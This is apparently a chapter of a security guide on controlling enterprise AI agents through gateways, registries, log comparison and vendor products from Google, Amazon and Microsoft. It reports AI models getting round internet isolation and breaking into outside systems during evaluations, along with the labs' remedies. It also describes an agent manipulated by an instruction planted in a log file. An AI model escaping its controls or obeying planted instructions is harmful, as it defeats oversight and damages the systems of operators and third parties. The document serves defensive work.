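### Enforcing the same rule twice

Podala Narasimha has two separate components enforce some of the same rules. In his example, an attacker plants an instruction in a log file, and an agent that reads the log tries to shut down a shop's checkout service by scaling it to zero running copies. The gateway's policy rejects any request to scale a service to zero. If the gateway is misconfigured, the Kubernetes API server still rejects the change under its own version of the rule.

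The gateway can identify the user and agent behind a request, and can stop the request earlier or send it to a person for approval. The API server has less information, but every change to the cluster has to go through it, so its rule applies even to requests that bypass the gateway.

The retailer could do the same with payments. The gateway would enforce the 500-euro limit and keep the running total for each invoice, and the payment system would separately refuse any agent's payment above 500 euros. The payment system would also need to recognise proof of approval, or it would block the 900-euro payments that a manager had agreed to.

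Two versions of a rule can become inconsistent, particularly when different teams write them in different languages. This can happen easily, as in Podala Narasimha's own sample, where the rule for the API server applies only to accounts in the agents' section of the cluster. A request that comes through the gateway reaches the API server from a tool server, whose account is in another section, so the rule wouldn't apply to it. His overall design calls for rules that match both kinds of account, but a company that copied the sample would have to add the second kind itself.

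He reports no measurements, so nobody knows how many harmful requests the second check would catch. It is still a sensible precaution for a few high-stakes rules, but duplicating every rule would double the maintenance and probably produce more mismatches.

### The gateway as a target

Closing the other routes makes the gateway more valuable to an attacker. The gateway may hold the keys to every production system, and those systems trust what it sends. Kodathala acknowledges that an attacker with full control of the gateway's host defeats the design, and Errico says the same of any system built to AARM.

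An attack may come through the gateway's own software. Many companies use LiteLLM as a gateway to language models. Kodathala cites a report that people downloaded tampered versions of it about 47,000 times in the three hours they were available. The figure is second-hand, and downloads don't show how many companies ran the software. But a company that installed it could have let an intruder into the gateway, where it had concentrated its keys.

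Several of the choices above limit the damage an intruder in the gateway can do. If each tool server holds only its own keys, the intruder can misuse the tools but can't steal the keys. If the payment system enforces its own limit, the intruder can't send 5 million euros in one payment.

The gateway should also run on a machine that agents have no credentials for, and send its log to a separate system. Kodathala's gateway links its log entries by hash so that an edit to one entry is detectable, but an intruder with full access could rewrite the whole log. The organisation could detect this only if it had stored the latest hash elsewhere.

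Anderson's condition that the mechanism be small enough to check also applies here. A gateway that also summarises data, runs language models and hosts tools has more code for an attacker to exploit, so those functions are better placed on another machine.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

In July 2026, OpenAI models circumvented controls meant to isolate them from the internet. The models were taking part in internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

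OpenAI says it is moving untrusted code into more isolated environments. It has also added network controls meant to ensure that compromising a single program or supporting service isn't enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. It is investing in automated tests in which its own models continuously attack the isolation.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning whenever models at or above the capability of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI had similar monitoring before July, but not on the evaluations involved in the incident, in which models broke into an outside company's systems. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but that is a judgment in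 hindsight about monitoring it improved using what it learned from the incident.

These changes delayed other work. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and was holding back a significant number of research workloads until they met a tougher security standard.

Anthropic reported on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems because internet access had mistakenly been left open in an outside evaluator's test environment. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

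Anthropic added a classifier that checks for attempts to leave a test environment and unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks outside evaluators to block all internet access by default except to the model, keep API keys outside the test environment, and verify the configuration before every evaluation. Anthropic blocks outbound traffic by default on its own computing clusters, as part of a security effort that began in April.

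These incidents show that a network restriction can fail through a flaw or a simple mistake, which is a good reason to combine it with other measures and keep testing it. Both companies were testing models' hacking abilities, so the incidents are not evidence of how likely an invoice agent is to leave its network. The accounts of the remedies are the companies' own, and neither has published results showing how well the new controls work.

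### Comparing the logs

Operators can test whether the gateway is the only route to production by comparing production's own access log with the gateway's decisions. Any agent request in that log without a matching decision bypassed the gateway.

The comparison is much easier if the gateway attaches a unique identifier to each request and the production system records it. Podala Narasimha's design does this with a trace that links the original task, the gateway's decision and the API server's log entry. Without an identifier, the retailer would have to match requests by time, amount and payee, and two 480-euro payments to the same payee in the same minute could be hard to tell apart.

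Suppose that on one day the gateway makes 6,300 decisions about payment requests, releasing 6,000 and refusing 300. The payment system's log for that day has 10,000 requests:

| Requests in the payment system's log | Number | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Match a request the gateway released | 5,970 | Came through the gateway |
| From the web shop's own account | 3,600 | Ordinary software |
| From finance employees' accounts | 350 | Presumably people |
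| From a nightly accounting script | 12 | Ordinary software that was missing from the list of callers |
| Made with the old API key | 68 | The marketing team's agent |

The retailer first removes the 5,970 matches, which leaves 4,030 requests. It then removes the 3,950 from the web shop and finance staff. It investigates the remaining 80 and finds that 12 came from a harmless script and 68 from the marketing team's agent, which still works because somebody forgot to cancel the old key. Bypasses therefore make up 68 of 6,038 known agent requests, or about 1.1%.

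That figure is a minimum, because some of the 350 requests from finance employees' accounts may have come from agents with employees' passwords.

The gateway also released 30 requests that never appeared in the payment system's log. These aren't bypasses, but the retailer should find out whether they got lost or the log is incomplete. Wang (2026) stresses in *ZeroGate* that permission to release a request doesn't show that it succeeded. In his test on Microsoft's cloud storage, he separately read back 4,800 approved writes and confirmed that their contents matched what the system had approved. Starting from approved requests can reveal lost or altered ones, but the retailer has to start from production's log to find bypasses.

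Finally, the retailer should compare the 300 refused requests with completed payments. If a payment with the same amount and payee as a refused request went through soon after the refusal without a decision, the agent may have found another route.

### Sending in an unregistered agent

Comparing logs finds only routes that someone has used. To find open routes before anyone uses them, the retailer can build a test agent, leave it out of the registry, and have it send harmless requests, such as one to read a dummy invoice.

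The test agent should call the gateway, which should refuse it because it has no registry record, and then call each production system directly. It should repeat this from every place where an agent might run. Six production systems and four starting places (the production cluster, the test cluster, the office network and an outside cloud account) make 24 direct calls. If 23 fail but the call from the office network to the invoice archive succeeds, the retailer has found a gap that might never have shown up in the logs.

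The unregistered agent's call could fail because the archive is down. To rule that out, a registered test agent should send the same request through the gateway at about the same time, and that request should succeed. The unregistered agent should also have a valid identity certificate for some of the calls. Otherwise the test would show only that the gateway rejects callers with no identity, not that it checks the registry.

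Wang recommends two further tests: calling directly with a registered agent's credentials, and stopping the gateway to see whether requests still reach production. Podala Narasimha proposes switching off one layer at a time to confirm that the next one works alone. In a test copy of its systems, the retailer could remove the 500-euro limit from the gateway and check that the payment system still refuses an unapproved payment of 900 euros.

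An organisation should report which routes it couldn't close as well as those it could. *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) maps the tools, programs and data stores that an agent can reach, and claims to prevent bypass only where no other path leads to the same effect. Its tests found 11 bypasses, all on paths outside that claim. This is limited evidence for the claim, because finding a bypass was itself a reason to exclude a path, but readers can still see where the protection ends.

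A test agent that works through a fixed list will also miss routes the testers didn't think of. Anthropic asks its outside evaluators to have the model under test look for weaknesses in its own environment, under close supervision and without internet access. The retailer could run a similar test in a copy of its systems that contains no real data. It could also repeat the simpler tests whenever someone changes the network, adds a production system or issues a new key.

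## Finding agents that were never registered

The gateway logs a refusal when an unregistered agent calls it, but its log can't show whether the retailer has other agents that never call it. Comparing the payment system's log with the gateway's decisions reveals some of these agents, but only those that have already used the payment system. To find the others, the retailer has to search the places where agents run, connect or cost money.

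### How common unlisted agents are

Most published figures on unregistered agents come from companies that sell a remedy. The highest is from a survey commissioned by Token Security, a vendor, and conducted by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, which questioned 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. According to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*, 41% had discovered previously unknown agents more than once.

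Other surveys asked different questions and got lower numbers. AvePoint, which sells data governance software, and Osterman Research surveyed 750 enterprise leaders. IDM's *One in Five Firms Blind to Unsanctioned AI Agents* reports that 21.1% of their organisations could not account for unsanctioned agent activity. Salt Labs, part of a security vendor, surveyed more than 380 professionals, and 33% had found an "unauthorized, shadow, or misconfigured" MCP server in the past 12 months, according to ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*. That category includes approved servers with bad settings. Vanson Bourne, a research firm apparently working for the consultancy Avanade, surveyed 3,600 decision-makers at large companies. Among those that had adopted AI quickly, 25% reported "loss of visibility, control or agent permissions", according to Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls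 need to work better* (2026).

The gap between 82% and 21% is smaller than it looks because the figures measure different things. The 82% are organisations that report having unknown agents, mostly because they searched and found some, while the 21% are organisations that can't say what unsanctioned agents are doing. A company that never searches will find none, so a high figure may partly reflect better searching. None of these surveys estimates what share of a company's agents is missing from its registry, which is the figure the retailer would want.

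Figures for AI tools in general are even less useful, because they include people who only paste an email into a chatbot. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cites Microsoft research in which 71% of UK employees had used AI tools their employer had not approved.

### Where to look

| Source | What it can find | What it misses | What causes false alarms |
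|---|---|---|---|
| Scans of laptops and servers | Known agent products, with the user and device | Agents on vendors' servers, unmanaged devices and scripts that employees wrote | Programs that someone installed and never used |
| Network and security logs | Traffic to language models and tool servers | Traffic that goes directly between cloud services, and models that run on the device | People using chatbots, and ordinary software that calls a model |
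| Cloud inventories | Agents that someone built with a cloud provider's agent service | Accounts that nobody connected to the inventory, and agents on plain rented servers | Ready-made agents from the vendor, and old tests |
| Sign-ins and permission grants | Services that employees have allowed to read their email, files or code | Agents that use a copied key or an employee's password | Grants that nobody uses, and assistants that take no actions |
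| Spending records | Subscriptions and bills for model use | Free tools, and agents that come with software the company already buys | Subscriptions that people use only for chat |

A search for unregistered agents can start with laptop scans, but these mostly recognise products on a list. The marketing team's agent may be a short script that calls a model, which would not be on any list. In the Token Security survey, 51% of respondents had found unknown agents in internal automation or scripting environments, the most common answer.

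Employees can also build agents inside a project tracker or sales system that the company already uses. These agents run on the vendor's servers, so a laptop scan misses them. Data often moves between cloud services without crossing the company's network, so network logs and gateways miss it too. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody’s watching how they use it* (2026) describes this pattern using customer data from Nudge Security, a vendor. Among customers with at least one agent, the median had seven, and more than half had agents on two or more platforms.

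The best way to find unregistered agents is to review permission grants, because an employee usually has to click "allow" before an agent can read anything. A grant lasts until somebody revokes it, and even an unused one is worth removing because attackers could exploit it. In 2025, attackers stole the tokens that customers had granted to Drift, an AI chat tool, and used them to take data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce systems.

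Sign-in records are much less help when an agent has no identity of its own. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports another Cloud Security Alliance survey, of 228 professionals, in which 43% said their organisations ran agents under shared service accounts and 31% under a human user's identity (respondents could give more than one answer). Activity at 3 a.m. or hundreds of requests a minute might suggest that an agent is using an account, but a nightly script can produce the same patterns.

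Spending records can reveal a cloud account that an employee opened with a company card. They work best for tools that go through purchasing. TechRadar's *Almost all AI tools are now running with no oversight from IT* reports that purchasing rules often miss browser extensions, based on data from 62 customers of Reco, a vendor. Recognising AI vendors in the records also takes work, since Nudge Security counted 2,927 of them across its customers.

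### Microsoft's discovery tools

Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents, became generally available in May 2026. Microsoft released its main functions for finding unregistered agents, discovery of local agents and registry sync with other clouds, only as previews, which may still change.

Defender for Endpoint, Microsoft's security software for computers, searches for agents on individual machines. Shteinberg (2026) announced in *The next frontier in endpoint security* that it could find more than 20 types of agent on Windows and macOS, although Microsoft's documentation for the feature mentions only Windows. For each agent, Defender shows the user, the device and any MCP servers it can detect.

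Defender counts each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent. A developer who runs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in 15 project folders on one laptop therefore counts as one agent, while 300 employees who each run it on their own laptop count as 300. This total isn't directly comparable to the number of records in the retailer's registry, where each record represents a job such as paying invoices.

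The search also requires Microsoft Defender's antivirus to be in active mode, which normally rules out machines that rely on another company's antivirus. Discovery doesn't raise alerts by itself, but security staff can write a rule that does. Shteinberg suggests one for any new agent with risky settings on a device linked to a privileged account.

Intune, Microsoft's device management service, can then block some of what Defender finds. The administrators' Shadow AI page covers consumer apps and standalone agents. In August 2026, it listed seven entries, of which administrators could block only OpenClaw, and only on Intune-managed Windows computers (Microsoft, 2026). A separate list covers developers' tools. *Manage And Monitor 40 Local AI Agents In Microsoft 365 Admin Centre* (Nair, 2026) gives the status of 23 of them in late November, when customers still had to opt in to the preview.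 Administrators could block seven of the 23. These included the Claude Code extension for a popular code editor but not the standalone Claude Code program, so a developer blocked from using the extension could switch to the program.

Microsoft's registry sync looks for agents on other companies' platforms. An administrator selects a platform and region, enters credentials and starts the sync, which copies the agents it finds into Microsoft's registry. Microsoft's documentation describes a preview that covers services from Amazon, Google, Salesforce and Databricks, with scheduled syncs to come in a later release. Administrators can only connect accounts they know about, so the sync would miss an account that marketing paid for with a company card without telling them.

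The connection is also a security risk. For Amazon's Bedrock service, Microsoft asks for a key that can run and delete agents as well as list them, so an intruder who stole the key could do the same.

In April, Microsoft (2026) planned to make registry sync generally available in July, but on 17 November Microsoft (2026) still labelled the latest version, called "connected platforms", a preview. This version removes stored keys for some connections and gives agents from more platforms, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's, their own identities. Microsoft expected to finish rolling it out in December.

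Amazon has announced Continuum for agents, which looks for agents without relying on registration. It searches Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds, according to a secondhand account, AiSeek's *AWS Opens a Gated Preview of Continuum for Agents Across Four Regions* (2026). Amazon opened it to selected customers on 1 December, too recently to judge which agents it misses.

A larger inventory isn't necessarily a better one. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft 365 Announcements at Ignite 2025* (2025) describes an administrator who had created a couple of agents but found 148 on Microsoft's list, because it included agents from Microsoft and third parties. Microsoft reports more than 50 million registered agents since May, but it says that agents customers build with several of its tools join Agent 365 automatically, so many of the 50 million may never have been reviewed.

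If the retailer's gateway accepted every agent with a registry entry, an automatic sync would approve the agents the retailer was trying to catch. The registry should put newly found agents in a separate state, such as "discovered", that carries no permissions.

### Estimating how many remain unseen

Two overlapping searches can give the retailer a rough estimate of how many agents it has missed. Suppose a scan of its computers finds 60 unregistered agents, a search of its network logs finds 50, and 30 appear in both. Together, the searches have found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 agents.

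The scan found 30 of the 50 agents in the logs, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the unregistered agents, its 60 finds imply a total of 100. With a agents in one search, b in the other and c in both, the estimate is

N ≈ a × b / c = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

About 20 agents therefore remain undetected. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in the next.

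Chance alone makes the total uncertain by about 15 agents in either direction. A bigger problem is that agents missing from the scan are usually more likely than others to be missing from the logs, while the estimate assumes they aren't. For example, an agent inside the retailer's sales platform isn't on the retailer's computers, and its traffic may never cross the retailer's network.

Suppose there are 40 such agents. The two searches still find 60 and 50 agents, with 30 in common, so the estimate stays at 100. But the real total is 140, and 60 agents remain unseen instead of 20.

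The estimate is also too low when some agents are merely hard for both searches to find. The easier ones tend to appear on both lists, which makes the overlap large relative to the number of agents that exist. The formula divides by this overlap, so it underestimates the total.

Mistakes in the lists can push the estimate either way:

- **Missed matches.** The scan may identify an agent by laptop and the logs by network address. If the retailer recognises only 25 of the 30 matches, the estimate rises to 120.
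- **False alarms.** If 10 of the scan's 60 finds are unused programs that don't appear in the logs, removing them lowers the estimate to about 83.
- **Searches of different places.** A laptop scan and a cloud inventory would have few agents in common however thorough they were. With an overlap of 5, the formula gives 600, which is meaningless.

The retailer should therefore clean up both lists and use searches that cover the same places. It can then treat 100 as a likely minimum. It could also plant ten harmless test agents, including one in the sales platform, and count how many the searches find. If both searches miss the one in the sales platform, the estimate probably leaves out the other agents there too.

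### What to do with an agent once it is found

The retailer first needs to find who is responsible for the agent. Defender lists a user for an agent on a laptop, and a permission grant is tied to the employee who gave it. A copied API key doesn't show who is using it, so the retailer would have to trace the requests by network address. If that fails, the retailer can disable the key and see who complains, which engineers call a scream test.

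The next step is to find out what the agent can reach and limit that access. Shteinberg describes a ChatGPT desktop app that had no cloud permissions of its own but could reach stored data and an encryption key through a linked Amazon account. An inventory that listed only the app's name would have made it look harmless.

The retailer then has to choose between immediate quarantine, which cuts off the agent's access until it has a valid record, and a grace period, which lets it keep working until a registration deadline. The marketing team's agent makes 68 payment requests a day, so a two-week grace period would allow another 952 without any check by the gateway. Quarantine would prevent that, but if the agent pays for advertising, a campaign might stop the same afternoon. Quarantine would also give other teams a reason to hide their agents.

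Quarantine seems right for an agent that can move money, change production data or send customer data outside the company. A grace period makes more sense for one that only reads low-sensitivity material. A third option for the marketing agent is for the retailer to cancel the copied key, give the agent its own identity and a record that expires in 14 days, and have the gateway hold every payment for approval. The campaign could continue, and having to approve 68 payments a day would encourage the team to finish registering the agent.

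Quarantine is harder when the agent uses an employee's login, because disabling the account also locks out the employee. Microsoft says the controls it announced in November can restrict a risky agent while preserving the employee's access. Many companies would have to quarantine the agent by hand. In the Salt Labs survey, only 17.5% could automatically stop an agent that began behaving unexpectedly in production.

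Once the immediate risk is under control, the retailer can register the agent, replace it or retire it. Registration suits an agent that does useful work and can operate within the rules. If a useful agent can't operate within them, the retailer should offer something else that does the same job. According to CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from ‘shadow AI’*, the NCSC recommends finding out why employees use unauthorised tools and providing approved alternatives where appropriate, since bans alone are unlikely to work.

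It is easy to retire an agent only partially. Only 21% of organisations in the Token Security survey had a formal process for retiring agents. In a survey for Cequence, another vendor, companies had paused or abandoned 31% of their agent pilots, and many of those pilots still had working credentials, according to Global Security Mag's *New Cequence & EMA Research*. If the retailer retires the marketing team's agent, it also has to cancel the copied API key.

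## What Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's products block

Google, Amazon and Microsoft each sell an agent registry and a way to block agents' requests. All three block requests mainly according to access policies that an administrator writes separately, so a company that only fills in the registry blocks very little. The companies changed these products during 2026, and some descriptions from the summer are already out of date.

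### Google Agent Gateway

Google's registry lists agents, MCP servers, skills and endpoints (the web addresses of other services that agents call). According to Google Cloud, the registry adds agents on supported services automatically. The customer has to add an agent by hand if it runs on an ordinary rented server, the customer's own machines or another provider's cloud.

The gateway has separate modes for requests that agents send and requests they receive. The outbound mode does most of the blocking. It refuses a call unless an access policy lets the agent's identity reach the destination, and it also looks up the destination in the registry.

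In August, Google Cloud said the gateway by default blocked remote agents, tools and MCP servers that were missing from the registry, though an administrator could choose to allow unregistered MCP servers and tools. By October, Google Cloud only recommended registering destinations, and an unregistered one needed a policy that covered its address. Under either version, the gateway would block the refund agent's currency tool until an administrator approved it. But because administrators can approve a destination without registering it, a reviewer who reads only the registry may miss some of the destinations agents can reach.

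Policies can also be looser for unregistered destinations than for registered ones. The gateway matches registered host names exactly, according to Google Cloud's *Route Agent Runtime traffic through Agent Gateway*. For unregistered hosts, Google Cloud's *IAM Access policies overview* describes policies that match only the beginning, the end or any part of the name. A policy that permits every host ending in "example.com" therefore also permits "notexample.com", which an attacker could buy.

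Administrators have a reason to write broad policies because agents need nine of Google's own services for routine work such as logging and tracing. Eight of these services have at least two addresses, and the administrator has to register every address the agent's software uses.

Google's gateway restricts callers less strictly than destinations. By default, it blocks traffic from agents without a Google agent identity, according to Google Cloud's *Set up Agent Gateway*, but any agent on a supported service has one. In a tutorial, Google says the gateway also denies requests from unregistered sources. However, Google automatically registers agents on Agent Runtime, its service for running custom agents. A developer's experimental agent there would get an identity and a registry record without anyone reviewing it.

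The gateway would block the experimental agent because no access policy covers it, but a single policy can cover every agent in a project or in the whole organisation. Google's tutorial uses such a policy to let all Agent Runtime agents in the project reach everything in the regional registry. If the retailer copied those settings into production, the gateway would let every agent later added to the project through to the payment system, where only the system's own permissions could stop it.

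An administrator can also remove an agent's record without affecting the running agent. The checks that Google Cloud lists for an outbound call cover the caller's identity and the destination's record, but not the caller's record. Withdrawing an agent's access is therefore a safer way to stop it than deleting its record.

### What Google's policies can read

For MCP calls, Google's access policies can check a tool's name and whether it is labeled read-only or destructive. The tool's developer normally supplies that label, so a policy that permits all read-only tools would also permit a malicious tool falsely labeled read-only.

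Conditions in these policies can't refer to the tool's arguments. The retailer could let invoice-payer call make_payment, but it couldn't use an access policy to limit the amount to 500 euros. It would have to enforce the limit in the payment system or connect the gateway to its own authorisation software, which Google supports. Google also offers "semantic governance" policies, which are rules written in plain language, but they are poorly suited to enforcing an exact payment limit.

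If an agent calls an ordinary web service instead of an MCP server, the gateway can't identify a tool. For an unregistered web service, a policy can still be based on the host, the path and the type of request, so it could allow an agent to read from an address but not write to it.

### Google's inbound mode and its coverage

In inbound mode, the gateway handles requests to agents that run on Agent Runtime, but it can't use the registry or access policies. It can screen prompts with Model Armor, Google's filter for harmful content and hidden instructions, or apply semantic governance policies, but a single gateway can't do both. It covers only requests that use the query or streamQuery method, so it doesn't screen those that use asyncQuery.

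Inbound mode therefore doesn't provide the rule against unregistered callers. It also protects only the agents themselves, while the retailer wants to keep unregistered agents away from its payment system.

Outbound mode covers agents on Agent Runtime and in Gemini Enterprise. An agent on a rented server can have a registry record without its traffic ever passing through the gateway. Google Cloud's *Govern your agents* describes a version for Kubernetes clusters outside Google Cloud, but Google offers it only as a limited preview.

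Even on Agent Runtime, someone has to bind each agent to a gateway. An organisation can make this compulsory with a policy that rejects any new or updated agent that doesn't name an approved gateway, but existing agents could keep running without a gateway until someone updates them. The policy takes up to 15 minutes to take effect. Google can't bind a gateway to Agent Runtime agents created before 29 April 2026, so the retailer would have to recreate those.

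Each gateway can govern up to 5,000 registered resources. That should be enough for the retailer, but a large company could reach the limit if it registered every address separately. It would then have to move some agents to another project or region, because all agents in the same project and region must use the same outbound gateway.

In August, Google's gateway didn't support VPC Service Controls, a Google product that sets a perimeter around a company's cloud resources to restrict data from leaving. Google Cloud now says the perimeter rules apply if the company configures the gateway to send agents' traffic through its private network.

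Google's threat detection service for Agent Runtime isn't available for an agent that uses the gateway, so the retailer's security team would give up some monitoring to get enforcement.

### Amazon's registry and gateway

Amazon's registry, which became generally available in August, is a "catalog and discovery layer" (AWS, 2026). It lists agents, tools, skills, MCP servers and other resources that customers define. It can also find agents on AgentCore's runtime and gateways across an organisation and add them automatically.

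The controls AWS describes for its registry determine who can search it and which records appear in the results. They don't block calls to tools, although AWS says administrators control what people in their organisation can "discover and use". If a curator rejects a tool's record, a developer who already has the tool's address and a valid credential can still call it.

Amazon also runs the registry separately from its enforcement products. In August it moved the registry out of AgentCore's part of its systems but left the gateway, identity and runtime services there, according to AWS's *Comprehensive registry migration guide*. The registry launched in five regions, while AWS made its policy product available in thirteen, including Frankfurt, which had no registry at launch.

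Customers attach a policy engine to a gateway in Amazon's AgentCore. Once the engine is set to enforce, it refuses any call that no Cedar policy permits. Unlike Google's access policies, Cedar policies can apply the retailer's 500-euro limit.

A gateway can run without a policy engine, however, and Trend Micro's *Configure policy engine for AgentCore gateway* shows administrators how to find gateways that do. Such a gateway can still restrict who calls it, using the policies described in AWS's *Resource-based policies for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* alongside Amazon's ordinary account permissions. But no Cedar rule checks what an accepted caller asks for. Presumably, any caller allowed to use the gateway can call any tool behind it, and the retailer's limit on payments wouldn't apply.

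Even with an engine attached, a gateway may not block anything. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* lists one mode that enforces decisions and another that only logs them. AWS makes logging the default in an experimental code library for setting up gateways, so a developer who didn't choose a mode would get a gateway that records refusals without carrying them out. But individual policies, according to AWS, are active unless someone sets them to log only, so an administrator who checked only the policies could easily conclude that they were being enforced.

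### Where Amazon's gateway stands

Google's gateway handles agents' outbound traffic, while Amazon's handles requests to the tools a customer has connected to it. Amazon's design is therefore better suited to keeping out unregistered callers, as long as the payment system accepts agents' requests only from the gateway.

The policies must also name the agents they permit. A Cedar policy that doesn't specify a caller permits any caller that passes the gateway's identity check. Even a well-written policy doesn't depend on the registry, so if a curator marks invoice-payer's record as deprecated, the policy that lets invoice-payer make payments stays in force.

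The retailer could write software that adds a Cedar policy when a curator approves an agent and removes the policy when the agent's record is deprecated or expires. This wouldn't be a large project, but Amazon's customers have to build and test this connection between the list and the checkpoint themselves.

Amazon's gateway offers less protection against unregistered destinations. It gives agents access only to tools that someone has connected to the gateway. But if the refund agent contacts an outside currency tool directly, the request bypasses the gateway, and the retailer would need a network rule to stop it.

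### Microsoft Agent 365 and Entra

Microsoft divides the work among three products. Agent 365 holds the registry. Entra Agent ID, a feature of Microsoft's identity service Entra, gives agents identities. Conditional Access, also part of Entra, controls whether an identity can get a token for a particular resource.

Entra also used to have an agent registry. Microsoft (2026) announced that the registry's pages would disappear after 1 May, that Agent 365 would become the single source for finding and managing agents, and that customers would have to register some agents again through a new API. Microsoft now says in its guidance that the registration APIs remain supported, so a company whose software uses the old one should check that it is still supported before relying on it.

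Agent 365's list is broader than Entra's. It includes agents from outside Microsoft and agents without an Entra identity, which don't appear in Entra. Conditional Access can't apply an agent policy to an agent that has no agent identity, so an administrator could see the marketing team's agent in the registry, know which team owns it and still have no Conditional Access rule that affects it.

An agent can also have an identity that Entra recognises while the template used to create that identity is missing from the registry. Microsoft calls these templates blueprints, and it warns that some existing ones may not appear in Agent 365 until someone registers them.

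Viewing the registry requires an administrator role but no particular licence. Applying Conditional Access rules to agents requires a paid licence, either Agent 365 or Microsoft 365 E7, according to Microsoft's *New service plans for Conditional Access and ID Protection for agents* (2026).

### What Conditional Access and quarantine stop

Conditional Access applies when an agent requests a token from Entra. Its rules can depend on the agent's identity, the resource requested and whether Microsoft has flagged the agent as risky. It doesn't check later tool calls, so it can't enforce a limit on payments. A token Entra issued before an administrator blocked the agent may also keep working until it expires.

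Conditional Access restricts the permissions an agent already has, but only if an administrator writes or turns on the restrictions, so it does not deny agents by default. Microsoft left customers' existing policies unchanged when it added the feature to its licences in July and August 2026, so buying the licence doesn't make Entra refuse unreviewed agents.

An administrator can get closer to the rule against unregistered callers by tagging agents. Simons (2025), who led Microsoft's identity business, described a preview of this feature in *Surfing the AI Wave*, giving the example of a policy that lets only agents approved by the HR department use HR systems. The retailer could tag every agent that has passed review and block the rest. The rule would cover agents with Entra identities and systems that require Entra tokens. Someone would have to remove the tag when an agent's registration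 expired.

Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes how administrators can turn agents off. They can disable one agent identity or one blueprint without affecting others, or use Conditional Access to block tokens across the whole organisation. Simons says disabling a blueprint immediately shuts down every agent created from it. That would be useful if all the copies of invoice-payer had the same flaw, but it would also stop any healthy agents that shared the blueprint.

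Quarantine is a separate control for agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents with little code. According to a Microsoft release plan, users who try to interact with a blocked agent get an error message. The agent's builders can see that it is blocked and can edit it, but they can't test their changes until an administrator unblocks it. Since quarantine restricts use of the agent but doesn't screen calls to production, an administrator who suspects that the agent's credentials were stolen should also disable its identity.

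None of this gives Microsoft's customers a general way to block agents from reaching unregistered destinations. Conditional Access can protect a system that relies on Entra for tokens, but an outside currency tool probably doesn't use Entra. Simons mentions network controls for agents but doesn't explain how they handle unapproved tools.

### The retailer's agents under each product

By default, none of the three products would stop the marketing team's agent from using its copied key, because the agent never calls a gateway or requests a token from Entra. The payment system has to refuse the agent. With Amazon's product, the payment system could accept agents' requests only from the gateway, and with Google's, only from the private network that the gateway uses. With Microsoft's, it could reject API keys and require Entra tokens.

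The developer's experimental agent is a better test of the products because it has a valid identity. Google's gateway would refuse its calls unless the retailer had written a policy covering the whole project. Amazon's would refuse them if the retailer had attached an engine, set it to enforce and named the permitted agents in its policies. Entra would issue the agent tokens for anything it had permission to use, unless the retailer had added a rule such as the one based on tags.

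Google gives the best protection when the refund agent tries to send customer details to the unapproved currency tool. Its gateway refuses the call by default if someone has bound the agent to the gateway.

A company will probably choose among these products according to where its agents already run. A Google customer should mainly check whether every agent is bound to a gateway and whether any policy covers agents as a group. An Amazon customer should look for gateways without an enforcing policy engine. A Microsoft customer should find out which agents in Agent 365 have no Entra identity, because Conditional Access rules for agents won't apply to them.

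| Question | Google Agent Gateway | Amazon AgentCore Gateway and AWS Agent Registry | Microsoft Agent 365 and Entra |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the registry list? | Agents, MCP servers, endpoints and skills | Agents, tools, skills, MCP servers and custom resources | Microsoft and other agents, with or without an Entra identity |
| What does the product refuse by default? | Outbound calls that no access policy permits | Calls that no Cedar policy permits, but only with an enforcing policy engine | Nothing merely because an agent is unregistered |
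| Which traffic does it cover? | Outbound calls from bound agents on Agent Runtime and Gemini Enterprise; some inbound calls to Agent Runtime agents, without a registry check | Calls to tools through the gateway | Requests for Entra tokens; use of Copilot Studio agents under quarantine |
| What can an administrator relax? | Permit unregistered destinations, cover many agents with one policy, or only log refusals | Remove the engine, write broad policies, or only log refusals | Narrow or turn off Conditional Access policies, or unblock an agent |
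| What is outside its reach? | Unbound agents, most agents on other platforms, and direct calls to production from them | Direct calls that skip the gateway | Agents without an Entra identity, calls that use API keys, and the contents of tool calls |
| Does it block unregistered callers? | Partly: it requires an identity and a policy, but registration can be automatic | Partly: policies can name permitted agents, but they don't consult the registry | Only if an administrator writes a rule, and only for agents with Entra identities |
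| Does it block unregistered destinations? | Yes by default, unless a policy permits the address | Only within the gateway, which offers only connected tools | No general block |

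## Trial mode, outages and emergency access

A gateway with good policies can still let everything through if someone left it in audit mode, a service it relies on has failed, or someone has used emergency access. The retailer needs rules for all three cases.

### Reading a "would have been blocked" report

In audit mode, the gateway evaluates each request and records what it would have refused, but lets the request through. Google Cloud calls this a dry run, advises customers to start with one, and recommends enforcement for production.

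Google Cloud's *Monitor traffic through Agent Gateway* mentions a log query that produces a single report of requests that "would have been blocked" by access policies, plain-language rules, Model Armor or the network perimeter. The log also records the tool the agent called and the registry entry the gateway matched to the request, so the retailer can group the requests by cause.

Suppose the retailer runs its gateway in audit mode for 30 days, and the report lists 1,200 requests that the gateway would have refused or held:

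| Requests | What the agent did | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 840 | Invoice-payer called the invoice archive's second address | The record lists only one address | Correct the record |
| 212 | The refund agent called a logging service | Nobody registered the service | Register the service |
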